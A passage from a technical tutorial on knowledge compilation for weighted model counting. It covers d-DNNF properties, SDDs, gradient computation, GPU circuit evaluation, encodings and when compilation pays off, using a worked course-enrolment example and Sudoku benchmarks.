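The usual result of such preparation is a circuit of AND and OR gates with literals as its inputs. One circuit for the course rules is

[L ∧ (P ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬A))] ∨ [¬L ∧ P ∧ (A ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬K))].

The circuit splits the problem on whether the student takes Logic. A student who takes Logic satisfies the first and third clauses, so the only remaining rule is that AI requires Probability. Such a student either takes Probability, with or without AI, or takes neither course. Without Logic, Probability is compulsory and Knowledge Representation requires AI. Compilers build circuits from many such splits.

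To compute the weighted count, a program replaces every literal with its weight, every AND with a multiplication and every OR with an addition. It then works upwards from the literals and evaluates each gate once.

| Gate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ¬P ∧ ¬A | 0.2 · 0.5 | 0.10 |
| P ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬A) | 0.8 + 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Branch with L | 0.5 · 0.90 | 0.45 |
| ¬A ∧ ¬K | 0.5 · 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬K) | 0.5 + 0.40 | 0.90 |
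| Branch with ¬L | 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Root | 0.45 + 0.36 | 0.81 |

The root averages two counts: 0.90 with Logic fixed to true, and 0.8 · 0.90 = 0.72 with Logic fixed to false. The result is 0.81, the same as the sum over nine worlds.

The circuit has 15 edges and needs five multiplications and three additions, whereas summing over the list of worlds needed 27 multiplications and eight additions. The difference is small for one student but grows quickly with more. If the rules apply separately to 20 students, there are 9^20 satisfying worlds, about 10^19, but 20 copies of the circuit under one AND gate have only 320 edges. Each edge requires at most about one arithmetic operation, so query time is linear in the size of the circuit, however many worlds it covers.

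### Decomposability and determinism

The replacement gives wrong answers on most circuits, but it is correct here because the gates have two properties. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) defines both, along with several others, and uses them to compare more than a dozen types of circuits and formulas.

The first is decomposability: the inputs of every AND gate share no variables. Let f and g be two such inputs. Every satisfying world of f ∧ g consists of a satisfying world u of f and a satisfying world v of g, and every such pair fits together, because no variable occurs in both. Hence

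WMC(f ∧ g) = Σ_u Σ_v w(u) · w(v) = (Σ_u w(u)) · (Σ_v w(v)) = WMC(f) · WMC(g).

If f and g share a variable, some pairs are contradictory, but the multiplication still includes them. The circuit (L ∧ P) ∧ ¬P has no satisfying world, yet it evaluates to 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.08.

The corresponding condition for OR gates is determinism, which requires that at most one input be true in any world. The worlds that satisfy the gate then form separate groups, one for each input, so their total probability is the sum of the groups' probabilities. The circuit P ∨ L violates this condition. It evaluates to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which exceeds 1 because the addition counts the worlds with both courses twice. Rewriting the circuit as P ∨ (¬P ∧ L) gives the correct probability, 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.9.

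Each literal has the right value, and each gate has the right value if its inputs do, so the root has the right value too. This holds when the two literals of each variable have weights p and 1 − p. With other weights, the circuit must also be smooth. A Boolean circuit that is decomposable and deterministic, with negation only on variables, is called a d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form).

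Decomposability and determinism explain why DNF formulas are easy to satisfy but hard to count. A DNF formula is decomposable once any terms containing both a variable and its negation are removed, but it is not deterministic if its terms overlap. Darwiche and Marquis found that decomposability alone allows a fast satisfiability test, while determinism alone makes none of the queries they study tractable.

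A program can check decomposability by listing the variables below each gate. Checking determinism is much harder, because deciding whether two inputs can both be true is a satisfiability problem. Compilers therefore guarantee determinism by construction, usually by putting a variable in one input and its negation in the other, as the course circuit does with L and ¬L.

### All the derivatives in one backward pass

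Training also needs the gradient, which a program can compute in a single pass from the root down to the literals. Fixing each of the four course variables to true and then to false would give the same result but take eight separate counts.

The pass starts with a derivative of 1 at the root. An addition gate passes its derivative unchanged to each input. A multiplication gate passes each input its derivative multiplied by the values of the other inputs. If a literal or gate feeds several gates, the program adds the derivatives from all of them. For P, the branch with Logic contributes 0.5 and the branch without it contributes 0.5 · 0.90 = 0.45, for a total of 0.95. The literal ¬P occurs once and receives 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. The difference, 0.70, is the gradient for P, as before.

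| Variable | Derivative for the literal | Derivative for its negation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| K | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| P | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |

The backward pass is ordinary backpropagation, but a naive implementation can take more than linear time. For a multiplication gate with k inputs, computing the product of all the other inputs separately for each input takes about k² steps. Dividing the gate's value by each input is faster but fails when an input is 0. Maene and De Raedt (2025), in *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting*, avoid both problems with two running products, one from the left and one from the right. For each input, they multiply the product of the inputs before it by the product of the inputs after it. The backward pass then takes time linear in the number of edges and memory linear in the number of gates.

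On 100 formulas from the 2021 Model Counting Competition, each compiled to a d-DNNF, their library took 7.8 milliseconds per gradient on average. PyTorch, the standard deep-learning framework, took 7,662 milliseconds, and the textbook backward pass, run in their library, took 289. By these figures, PyTorch's overhead on very large graphs made it about 26 times slower than the same library running the textbook method, and the better algorithm, with shortcuts that depend on the kind of arithmetic, was about 37 times faster than that method. A second framework, JAX, ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory.

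### What smoothness adds

The gradients in the last table are right, but some of the numbers they come from look odd. The derivative for the literal K should be 0.65, the count with Knowledge Representation fixed to true, but the table has 0 because K appears nowhere in the circuit.

The same fault appears in a simpler query, counting the satisfying worlds. With every weight set to 1, the root should evaluate to 9, but it evaluates to 4. In P ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬A), for example, the first input covers two worlds because it leaves A open, and the second covers one, but the addition counts each input as one.

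A circuit is smooth if all inputs of every OR gate mention the same variables. To make it so, a program multiplies in a factor (x ∨ ¬x) wherever x is missing. These factors are always true, so they don't change the formula, but each adds w(x) + w(¬x) to the arithmetic. The branch with Logic becomes

L ∧ (K ∨ ¬K) ∧ [(P ∧ (A ∨ ¬A)) ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬A)],

which with weights of 1 evaluates to 2 · (2 + 1) = 6. The other branch gives 3 after the same repair, and the total is 9.

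When the two weights of each variable are p and 1 − p, the missing factors equal 1, so the unsmoothed circuit still gave 0.81. The gradients were also correct, because a missing factor adds the same amount to the derivatives of x and ¬x, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. Training on a neural network's probabilities can therefore skip smoothing, but computing conditional probabilities from the derivatives requires it. In the smooth circuit, the derivatives for K and ¬K are 0.65 and 0.85, and 0.2 · 0.65 / 0.81 again gives about 0.16 for the course's probability among legal enrolments. The unsmoothed circuit would give 0. The Bayesian-network encoding also needs smoothness, since some of its variables have weight 1 for both literals.

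Smoothing takes little computation compared with obtaining the other two properties, though the obvious method, adding missing variables one by one at each gate, can take quadratic time. In *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits*, Shih, Beame and colleagues (2019) gave a nearly linear method for circuits that follow a vtree, a binary tree over the variables that fixes how every AND gate splits them. In the order of the tree's leaves, the variables missing at any gate form at most two unbroken runs, and gates can share the factors for overlapping runs. On a circuit of size 8.5 million, built as a worst case for the old method, the new method took 4.13 seconds and the old one 6,050. They also showed how to compute all the derivatives in linear time without smoothing, if the weights are positive and the arithmetic allows subtraction and division.

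### Which property buys which query

Other queries need different combinations of properties. To find the weight of the most probable world, for example, a program can replace each addition with a maximum. On the smoothed course circuit this gives 0.16, the largest weight in the table of worlds. To recover a world with that weight, the program follows the larger input of each OR gate down from the root. Four enrolments tie at this weight. They all include Probability and exclude Knowledge Representation, while Logic and AI are each optional. The circuit must be smooth, because the unsmoothed version returns 0.40, which is more than any world weighs. But considering the same world twice doesn't change a maximum, so the circuit doesn't have to be deterministic, as Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits*.

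Probabilistic circuits, which represent a distribution directly, have different requirements. Their sum gates have weighted inputs, so each gate represents a mixture of simpler distributions. Several components may assign probability to the same world, and those contributions should be added. Computing the total probability and the marginals (the probabilities of single variables or small groups) therefore requires only decomposability and smoothness. Finding the most probable world also requires determinism. Suppose a circuit mixes two distributions over worlds a, b and c equally. The first gives a probability 0.6 and b 0.4, while the second gives c 0.6 and b 0.4. Replacing the sum with a maximum selects a or c, each with probability 0.3, and misses b, whose two contributions sum to 0.4. Without determinism, finding the most probable world is NP-hard. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal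 Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) also lists taking powers and logarithms of a circuit's distribution as #P-hard without determinism.

Some queries combine two separately compiled circuits, such as how likely an enrolment is to satisfy both a department's rules and the university's. Joining the roots with an AND gate usually destroys decomposability, since both circuits mention the same courses. If both follow the same vtree, a program can multiply them gate by gate instead. If a gate in one circuit is f₁ ∧ f₂, a gate in the other is g₁ ∧ g₂, and both split the variables into {L, P} and {A, K}, their conjunction is (f₁ ∧ g₁) ∧ (f₂ ∧ g₂), and its two halves still share no variables. For OR gates, the program pairs every input of one with every input of the other. It processes each pair of gates only once, so time and size are at most proportional to the product of the two circuits'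 sizes. If one circuit split the variables into {L, A} and {P, K} instead, the two halves would share variables. Darwiche and Marquis show that no polynomial-time method conjoins arbitrary pairs of d-DNNFs unless P = NP.

Even with a shared vtree, multiplying circuits works only for a limited number of them. Each clause of a CNF formula has a tiny circuit, but the sizes can multiply each time two circuits are combined, so the final circuit can grow exponentially with the number of clauses.

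| Query | Boolean circuit with weighted literals | Probabilistic circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is any world possible? | decomposable | decomposable | linear |
| Total weight, marginals | decomposable, deterministic, smooth | decomposable, smooth | linear |
| Most probable world | decomposable, smooth | decomposable, deterministic, smooth | linear |
| Product of two circuits | decomposable, same vtree | decomposable, smooth, same vtree | product of the sizes |

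A vtree can help even with a single circuit. When the weights are estimated from limited data, the weighted count is uncertain too, and its variance measures that uncertainty. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the variance if the circuit is deterministic and follows a vtree, in time quadratic in the circuit's size plus the square of the number of variables. The variance depends on pairs of satisfying worlds, so the algorithm works through pairs of gates, which again have to split the variables the same way. The paper also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for d-DNNFs without a vtree unless P = NP, although the count itself takes linear time.

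Queries that mix sums and maxima, such as finding the most probable values of some variables while summing over the rest, are easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample to a published condition for answering such queries in one pass. The circuit (X ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ ¬Y) is decomposable, deterministic and smooth. With all weights 1, the maximum over X of the sum over Y is 2, because two worlds have X = true. The published algorithm returns 1 because it takes a maximum at the OR gate where it should add. The gate's inputs are mutually exclusive only because of Y, and once Y is summed out, both are true when X is. Wang and colleagues restore correctness by requiring that the maximized variables alone make the inputs mutually exclusive.

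### Other arithmetic on the same circuit

Replacing addition with a maximum is one case of a general method called algebraic model counting. The program may use any two operations ⊕ and ⊗ that form a commutative semiring, which means that both are associative and commutative, ⊗ distributes over ⊕, and there is a zero and a one that behave as usual. The derivation for AND gates used only these laws, so it still holds.

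The circuit decides satisfiability when its operations are "or" and "and", and it counts worlds or adds up their weights when they are addition and multiplication. It can also compute derivatives if each literal has a pair of numbers, its weight and the derivative of that weight. Pairs add component by component and multiply by the product rule, (a, b) ⊗ (c, d) = (ac, ad + cb), so the root's second number is the derivative of the weighted count.

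Maene and De Raedt extended the backward pass in the same way. They define the gradient in any semiring as a list with one count for each literal, taken with that literal fixed to true. This definition works even where calculus doesn't apply. In the "or"/"and" semiring, for example, the gradient gives whether the rest of the formula is still satisfiable when each literal is true. If the program samples the inputs according to the weights, the same pass gives an unbiased estimate of the ordinary gradient.

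Storing all second derivatives can take memory proportional to the square of the number of variables, even for smooth d-DNNFs. Maene and De Raedt argue that optimisation methods based on second derivatives are unlikely to run in linear time on circuits.

### Why linear time can still be slow

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it applies the same operation to long blocks of neighbouring numbers, as in the matrix multiplications of a neural network. But a circuit compiled from logic consists mostly of gates with a few inputs each, scattered across memory. Neurosymbolic systems typically evaluated these gates one at a time, with parallelism only across the examples in a batch. Several groups found that circuits ran slower on GPUs than on ordinary processors, and one concluded that the circuits were too sparse for GPUs.

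KLay, the system by Maene and colleagues, reorganises the circuit into layers. A gate's layer is its height, the length of the longest path down to a literal. In the course circuit, ¬P ∧ ¬A and ¬A ∧ ¬K have height 1, the two OR gates above them height 2, the two branches height 3 and the root height 4. KLay copies a literal needed higher up, such as L, through each layer in between, so that every gate takes its inputs from the layer directly below. It also merges identical subcircuits.

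Two lists of positions describe each layer. The first gives the values to take from the layer below, and the second gives the gate each value goes to. To compute the second layer, the program selects P (0.8), ¬P ∧ ¬A (0.10), A (0.5) and ¬A ∧ ¬K (0.40). It assigns the first two to one gate and the last two to another, then adds the values at each gate. The copies of L, ¬L and P move up in the same operation. GPU libraries have fast routines for both steps, so the whole circuit takes four parallel operations, alternating between products and sums.

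Maene and colleagues timed a forward and backward pass for batches of 128 examples. Their largest circuit, with 1.1 million nodes, encodes valid paths on a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft.

| Constraint | Nodes in the original circuit | Gate by gate, GPU | KLay, CPU | KLay, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 2,408 | 42.7 ms | 0.45 ms | 0.46 ms |
| Paths on a 4 × 4 grid | 6,610 | 107.8 ms | 0.53 ms | 0.49 ms |
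| Label hierarchy | 9,730 | 175.6 ms | 1.41 ms | 1.03 ms |
| Warcraft paths | 1,110,234 | 18,931 ms | 18.55 ms | 1.59 ms |

At the old speed, the circuit computations for 10,000 training steps on the Warcraft task would take 53 hours. With KLay they would take 16 seconds, less than the 28 seconds the neural network needs at 2.80 milliseconds per step. The GPU helps only with large circuits. On the Sudoku task, most of the speedup comes from the layers, and a CPU is just as fast.

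Probabilistic circuits learned from data have a different bottleneck. Their sum gates often have hundreds of weighted inputs, which provides plenty of regular work, but the same values are loaded from memory repeatedly. In *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024) examined a circuit with about 150 million edges in which most product gates feed 256 sum gates. The sum layers took over 50 times as long as the product layers, mainly because of this repeated loading. Their system, PyJuice, assigns each processor a block of sum gates and loads each input once per block. Much of the calculation then becomes matrix multiplication, for which GPUs have special hardware. They also tested a hidden Markov model, a standard model of sequences that can be written as a probabilistic circuit. With 130 million edges and 60,000 training samples, PyJuice took 2.9 seconds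 to train it, compared with 91.6 seconds for the older circuit library Juice.jl and 935 seconds for Dynamax, a library made for such models.

PyJuice's advantage over Juice.jl shrinks when more than 90 percent of a circuit's edges have been removed. Circuits compiled from logic are far sparser than that. In the largest random circuits that Maene and colleagues tested, fewer than one in a million of the possible edges between layers exist. Block methods therefore help little with constraints, and dense mixtures gain little from KLay's lists of positions.

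Both systems usually work with logarithms, since long products of probabilities become too small for the computer's number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, a product of 150 factors of one half rounds to zero. With logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, but addition becomes ln(eᵃ + eᵇ), which takes longer to compute. A program normally finds the largest input and subtracts it from the others before taking exponentials. *Speeding up Log-Sum-Exp* (2026) uses specialised GPU routines for this operation and reports forward passes about 1.7 times as fast as PyJuice's default on circuits for MNIST images. *REASON* (2026) instead proposes custom hardware for logical and probabilistic circuits. Maene and colleagues object to separate hardware in general, because moving the network's outputs to another device and back can cancel the gain in speed. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), a system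 for building neurosymbolic models, evaluates its circuits with their software, KLay.

These methods reduce the time per edge, but they don't shrink large constraints. When Maene and colleagues put KLay into DeepProbLog, a pass over the training data for one-digit MNIST addition fell from 242 seconds to 1.3, partly because KLay can process a whole batch with different sums at once. The circuits for all possible sums together had 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. Marra and colleagues note that faster evaluation also doesn't reduce the computation needed to build such circuits.

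## How a formula is compiled and where the time goes

A compiler can build a circuit top-down, by splitting the whole formula into smaller and smaller cases, or bottom-up, by making a tiny circuit for each clause and combining them. Both methods compile the course rules instantly, but they run into different problems on large formulas.

### Top-down: recording a search

Top-down compilers such as c2d and D4 search through cases like a SAT solver, and the circuit is a record of the search. After each branch, the compiler drops the clauses that already hold and deletes false literals from the others. In the course rules, setting L to false shrinks the clause P ∨ L to P, so P must be true. Branching on L first, then on P if L is true and on A if L is false, gives the 15-edge circuit from the previous section.

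Each step of the search adds gates. A branch on x becomes an OR gate with x in one input and ¬x in the other. A forced value such as P becomes an extra input to an AND gate. The finished circuit is deterministic and decomposable by construction, so neither property needs to be checked.

With branching alone, the number of cases would still grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Compilers avoid much of this work by splitting and caching. Suppose a machine has 40 parts in a row, and two neighbouring parts cannot both be faulty. If xᵢ means that part i is faulty, the formula has 39 clauses, from ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ to ¬x₃₉ ∨ ¬x₄₀, and 267,914,296 satisfying worlds. When the compiler branches on x₂₀ and sets it to false, no remaining clause connects parts 1–19 with parts 21–40. The compiler handles these two components separately and joins their circuits with an AND gate. The components have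 10,946 and 17,711 satisfying worlds, so even a compiler that listed every world would list 28,657 instead of 193,864,606 combinations.

Caching helps when the search arrives at the same remainder twice. Suppose the compiler works left to right instead. Setting x₁ to true forces x₂ to be false and leaves the clauses on parts 3–40. Setting both x₁ and x₂ to false leaves the same clauses, so the compiler looks them up in a table, finds the gate it already built for them, and adds an edge to it. Every remainder is a chain that starts at some part and runs to the end, so there are at most 40 of them, and the circuit grows linearly with the length of the row.

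The choice of branching variable determines how often the formula splits. c2d plans the splits before the search starts. *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023* (Fichte and Hecher, 2025) describes D4 as looking for splits during the search, using an algorithm that divides a network into weakly connected parts. Many model counters, including SharpSAT-TD, run the same kind of search but return a single count instead of a circuit, so they must search again when the weights change.

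### Bottom-up: conjoining clauses

Bottom-up compilers usually produce a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a d-DNNF that follows a vtree. Each inner node of the vtree divides the variables below it into a left set and a right set. The SDD writes a formula over these variables as

f = (p₁ ∧ s₁) ∨ … ∨ (pₙ ∧ sₙ),

where the formulas pᵢ, called primes, mention only the left set, and the formulas sᵢ, called subs, mention only the right set. Exactly one prime is true in any world. Primes and subs are themselves SDDs for the lower parts of the vtree, down to single literals and constants.

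If the top of the vtree for the course rules puts L and P on the left and A and K on the right, each clause has two prime-sub pairs.

| Clause | Prime | Sub |
|---|---|---|
| P ∨ L | P ∨ L | true |
| | ¬P ∧ ¬L | false |
| ¬A ∨ P | P | true |
| | ¬P | ¬A |
| ¬K ∨ A ∨ L | L | true |
| | ¬L | ¬K ∨ A |

To conjoin two SDDs, the compiler conjoins every prime of one with every prime of the other, drops the contradictions, and conjoins the corresponding subs for the rest. The first two clauses give three pairs: P with true, L ∧ ¬P with ¬A, and ¬L ∧ ¬P with false. Conjoining the third clause completes the SDD.

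| Prime | Sub | Weight of prime · weight of sub |
|---|---|---|
| L ∧ P | true | 0.40 · 1 = 0.40 |
| ¬L ∧ P | ¬K ∨ A | 0.40 · 0.90 = 0.36 |
| L ∧ ¬P | ¬A | 0.10 · 0.50 = 0.05 |
| ¬L ∧ ¬P | false | 0.10 · 0 = 0 |

The products again add up to 0.81.

The order in which the compiler adds clauses affects how much work it does. If it starts with the second and third clauses, the prime ¬L ∧ ¬P gets the sub ¬A ∧ ¬K, because those clauses allow a student to take neither Logic nor Probability. Adding the first clause turns this sub into "false", which wastes the one gate built for it. On a large formula, the intermediate circuits can be much larger than the final one. In the extreme case, an unsatisfiable formula compiles to the single constant "false", but the circuit for all but one of its clauses may be too large for memory. A top-down compiler uses every clause from the start, so it never builds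 circuits for cases that a later clause rules out.

In return, bottom-up compilation lets a program add rules to a finished circuit, and the shared vtree lets it multiply that circuit by others.

### The cost of a canonical form

A formula can have many SDDs for the same vtree. For example, a compiler could write P ∨ L with four primes, one for each combination of L and P. Three of these primes have the sub "true" and one has the sub "false". Compression merges all primes that have the same sub, which here leaves two primes, P ∨ L and ¬P ∧ ¬L. After compression and the removal of some trivial gates, every formula has exactly one SDD for a given vtree, called its canonical SDD. A program can then tell whether two formulas are equivalent by checking whether their SDDs have the same memory address.

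Without compression, conjoining SDDs of sizes n and m takes time at most proportional to n · m. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2015), in *On the Role of Canonicity in Knowledge Compilation*, proved that this bound does not hold with compression. Their example is a function of variables X₁ to Xₘ and Y₁ to Yₘ that is true when the first true Y has the same index as a true X. The function also has a variable Z that doesn't affect its value. The vtree separates Z from the other variables at the top, then separates the X variables from the Y variables.

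An uncompressed SDD can split into cases according to which Y variable is the first true one. There are 2m + 1 cases, each a simple conjunction, and the SDD's total size is proportional to m². Compression has to merge all the cases whose sub is "true" into one prime, which then has to branch on the X variables alone. Each of the 2^m combinations of X values leaves a different condition on the Y variables, so none of the branches can merge. With m = 20, there are more than a million branches. Conjoining two canonical SDDs, or even fixing one variable in a canonical SDD, can therefore take exponential time.

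Compilation with compression still did much better than compilation without it when Van den Broeck and Darwiche tested both on formulas from two collections of hardware circuits. The table gives the SDD size and compilation time for some of their tests. In the column "with vtree search", the compiler also changed the vtree during compilation to keep the SDD small.

| Formula | Variables | Clauses | Canonical, with vtree search | Canonical, fixed vtree | Uncompressed, fixed vtree |
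|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cm82a | 25 | 62 | 225 (0.01 s) | 363 (0.00 s) | 683 (0.00 s) |
| cm138a | 50 | 114 | 463 (0.02 s) | 890 (0.01 s) | 9,201,336 (109 s) |
| my adder | 212 | 612 | 2,793 (0.24 s) | 4,408 (0.02 s) | 35,754 (0.04 s) |
| unreg | 149 | 336 | 3,056 (0.66 s) | 668,531 (263 s) | failed |
| cht | 205 | 650 | 4,832 (1.24 s) | 13,311 (0.36 s) | failed |

In the harder collection, 17 formulas compiled with compression, and only one of these compiled without it. The others ran out of memory.

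The reason is that the n · m guarantee covers a single conjunction, while a compiler performs thousands. Conjoining k SDDs of size n can still produce a result of size n^k. A canonical form reduces the number of separate conjunctions because the compiler can reuse earlier results when it combines the same two formulas again, even if it reached them by a different route. Without compression, the same formula can have different SDDs, so the compiler repeats the work and stores another copy. On the formulas that compiled both ways or only with compression, Van den Broeck and Darwiche recorded 67,809 sizeable conjunctions with compression and 1,626,591 without. The results averaged 2.7 percent of n · m in size with compression and 10.1 percent without. The exponential worst case was rare in these tests.

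### Treewidth and the order of variables

Two formulas with the same number of variables can take very different amounts of time to compile. Compilation time depends more on how the clauses connect the variables, and the standard measure of this is treewidth. To find it, we put the variables into overlapping groups and arrange the groups in a tree. Every clause must have all its variables together in at least one group, and the groups that contain a given variable must be connected in the tree. The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width possible.

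The row of machine parts has treewidth 1, with the groups {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} and so on. The course rules have treewidth 2, with the groups {L, P, A} and {L, A, K}. Once a compiler has fixed L and A, it can handle P and K separately. In general, fixing the variables that two neighbouring groups share splits the formula at that point. A compiler that follows the tree therefore takes time linear in the number of variables but, in the worst case, exponential in the treewidth.

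Finding the treewidth is NP-hard, so solvers use heuristics that find a good tree decomposition but perhaps not the best. SharpSAT-TD first computes a decomposition this way, then uses it to choose the branching variables.

A low treewidth helps only if the compiler uses it. Suppose a machine has 20 pairs of sensors, and the two sensors in each pair must agree (xᵢ ⇔ yᵢ). The formula for this constraint has treewidth 1. A vtree that keeps each pair together gives an SDD with a few gates per pair. A vtree that puts all the x sensors on the left and all the y sensors on the right needs 2^20 primes at the top, because each reading of the x sensors requires a different reading of the y sensors. A top-down compiler immediately detects that the pairs are independent, but a bottom-up compiler keeps the vtree it was given unless it searches for a better one. In the table, vtree search made the SDD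 for unreg more than 200 times smaller and cut the compilation time from 263 seconds to 0.66. On easy formulas, the search took more time than it saved.

### Encodings

Most compilers accept only true-or-false variables, so a Sudoku cell, which can hold any one of nine digits, has to become nine variables, one for each digit. This is called one-hot encoding, and it needs extra clauses to make exactly one of the nine true. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* gives the sizes of both encodings for Sudoku. With one nine-valued variable per cell, the 9 × 9 grid has 81 variables and 810 rules of the form "these two cells differ". In one-hot form it has 729 variables and 10,287 clauses. Of these clauses, 81 require every cell to have a digit, 2,916 prevent any cell from having two, and 7,290 encode the original rules, each of which becomes nine clauses. The overhead comes from the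 available software, because circuits can in principle branch on many-valued variables directly.

Extra variables can also make a formula much easier to compile. Without carries, a formula for multi-digit addition has to relate each digit of the sum to all the digits to its right. With a variable Cₖ for the carry out of column k, the rule for one column is

Aₖ + Bₖ + Cₖ₋₁ = Yₖ + 10Cₖ,

where A and B are the two numbers and Y is the sum. The digits determine the carries, so the new variables don't add any satisfying worlds, and both literals of a carry get weight 1. Neighbouring columns now share only a single carry, and the treewidth stays the same however long the numbers are.

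The circuit mirrors addition by hand, one column at a time. For each of at most 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, an AND gate joins the two digits, the resulting digit of the sum, and the gate for the incoming carry. One OR gate collects the combinations that produce a carry, and another collects the rest. Each column needs about 1,000 edges, so adding two fifteen-digit numbers takes about 15,000, even though there are 10^30 digit worlds. A compiler produces such a circuit only if its variable order or vtree follows the columns. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* reports that SDD compilation scales well with the number of digits under this condition.

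The difficulty of exact inference on a task can depend on how the task is encoded. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, point out that one paper introduced an approximate method because existing systems couldn't handle multi-digit addition. They note that a later paper encoded the task differently, which made the exact computation linear in the number of digits.

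Multiplication has no such convenient encoding, because a middle column of the result depends on many pairs of digits from both numbers. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* adds variables for single-digit products and running sums as well as carries, but exact SDD compilation still fails on the larger versions of the task.

### When compilation pays for itself

Let T_compile be the compilation time, t_circuit the time for one query on the finished circuit, and t_direct the time for one query by some method that needs no compilation. N queries take N · t_direct directly and T_compile + N · t_circuit with the circuit. Compilation is therefore faster overall when

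N > T_compile / (t_direct − t_circuit),

provided that the circuit is faster per query at all.

Enumerating the worlds of a 30-variable constraint took 1.07 seconds per sum at a billion worlds per second. Suppose compilation takes an hour and a pass through the circuit takes 1 millisecond. Compilation then breaks even after 3,600 / (1.07 − 0.001) ≈ 3,368 queries, or 53 batches of 64 examples. The full training run of 640,000 queries would take nearly eight days by enumeration and 71 minutes with the circuit, including the 60 minutes of compilation. A second training run with the same constraint would take 11 minutes, since the circuit can be loaded from disk.

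An hour is a pessimistic estimate for compiling such a small formula. Van den Broeck and Darwiche's compiler took 0.01 seconds on cm82a, which has 25 variables, while enumerating its worlds once would take 0.03 seconds at the same rate of a billion per second. In that case, compiling saves time from the first query.

With hundreds of variables, enumeration is infeasible, so the alternative to compiling is a model counter. A counter does much the same search as a top-down compiler, so t_direct is close to T_compile. If both take an hour, compilation saves time from the second query on. The break-even point is high only when compilation is slow and a fast direct method exists. The 6 × 6 Sudoku could be such a case. It has 28,200,960 valid boards, so a program that had stored them all could go through the list in about 0.03 seconds at a billion boards per second. If compilation took an hour,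 it would then need well over 100,000 queries to break even.

The rule also assumes that compilation finishes. Nobody can reliably predict T_compile from the formula, so users set time and memory limits and try to compile it.

### A new formula for every example

DeepProbLog, the language in which MNIST addition first appeared, treats each training example as a query to a logic program. It collects the ways the program can derive the example's label, turns them into a formula, and compiles that formula. Different labels lead to different formulas.

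If the system compiles afresh for every example, each query costs T_compile + t_circuit, and the circuit saves time only if this sum is below t_direct. Storing the circuits helps when formulas recur. With M different formulas and N queries in total, compilation pays when

N / M > T_compile / (t_direct − t_circuit).

The break-even number is the same as before, but each formula now has to reach it on average.

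How often formulas recur depends on the task. In MNIST addition, the sum determines the formula except for the names of the images, so examples with the same sum can share a circuit. The table shows how many different sums a training set contains on average if the digits are random.

| Digits per number | Training examples | Possible sums | Different sums in the training set | Compilations avoided in the first pass |
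|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 19 | 19 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 199 | about 198 | 99% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1,999 | about 1,800 | 82% |
| 4 | 7,500 | 19,999 | about 5,900 | 21% |

Each circuit is used for nearly 1,600 examples per pass with one-digit numbers, but only 1.3 with four-digit numbers. For four digits, the cache therefore saves little in the first pass and more in later ones, when the same examples return. Over ten passes, it reduces the number of compilations from 75,000 to 5,900. If compiling one of these formulas took ten seconds and the other times were as above, the circuit would have to be used ten times to make up for the compilation time, which would take eight passes. The system also has to keep all 5,900 circuits in memory or on disk.

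For addition, it is better to make the label part of the formula. The carry encoding does this by treating the digits of the sum as variables. For an example labeled 3916, the program gives weight 1 to the correct digits of the sum and weight 0 to all others. One circuit then works for every label, so M is 1 and the original break-even rule applies again. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* trains its networks this way.

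This works when the examples differ only in facts that can become weights. If each example has its own road map or database, the clauses change, and one formula that covers all possible maps may be too large to compile. Caching can still save some work if the formulas share parts. An SDD compiler that uses the same vtree throughout can keep its table of earlier conjunctions from one example to the next, so it compiles a shared group of rules only once. The savings depend on the order of the conjunctions, because a rule specific to one example makes every later result specific to that example too.

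### Where compilers stop: Sudoku

Exact compilation can quickly reach its limit as Sudoku boards grow. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* tested three board sizes, allowing SDD compilation two hours and 64 GiB of memory.

| Board | Variables (one-hot) | Clauses | Valid boards | Exact compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 336 | 288 | succeeds as an SDD |
| 6 × 6 | 216 | 1,872 | 28,200,960 | only with compilers such as D4, not as an SDD |
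| 9 × 9 | 729 | 10,287 | 6.67 × 10^21 | no known compiler succeeds |

The my_adder formula has almost as many variables as the 6 × 6 Sudoku board and compiles to an SDD in a fraction of a second. Its columns form a chain. In a Sudoku, every cell shares rules with its row, column and box, so no small set of cells separates the board into independent parts.

D4 gets further than SDD compilers because it can split the variables differently in every branch. The way the remaining rules separate may depend on the values of the cells already fixed, but an SDD has to use the same vtree in every branch. However, D4's circuit for the 6 × 6 board can't be multiplied with other circuits in the way a shared vtree allows. It accepts a separate weight for each variable but not a probabilistic circuit that represents dependencies between cells.

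A compiled circuit therefore still cannot compute the exact loss for a photograph of a filled 9 × 9 grid, so training has to approximate it, for example by multiplying the probabilities of individual rules or compressing the constraint into a chain of small matrices. The clues in a printed puzzle make the problem far easier, but each puzzle then has its own formula.

### Competition results

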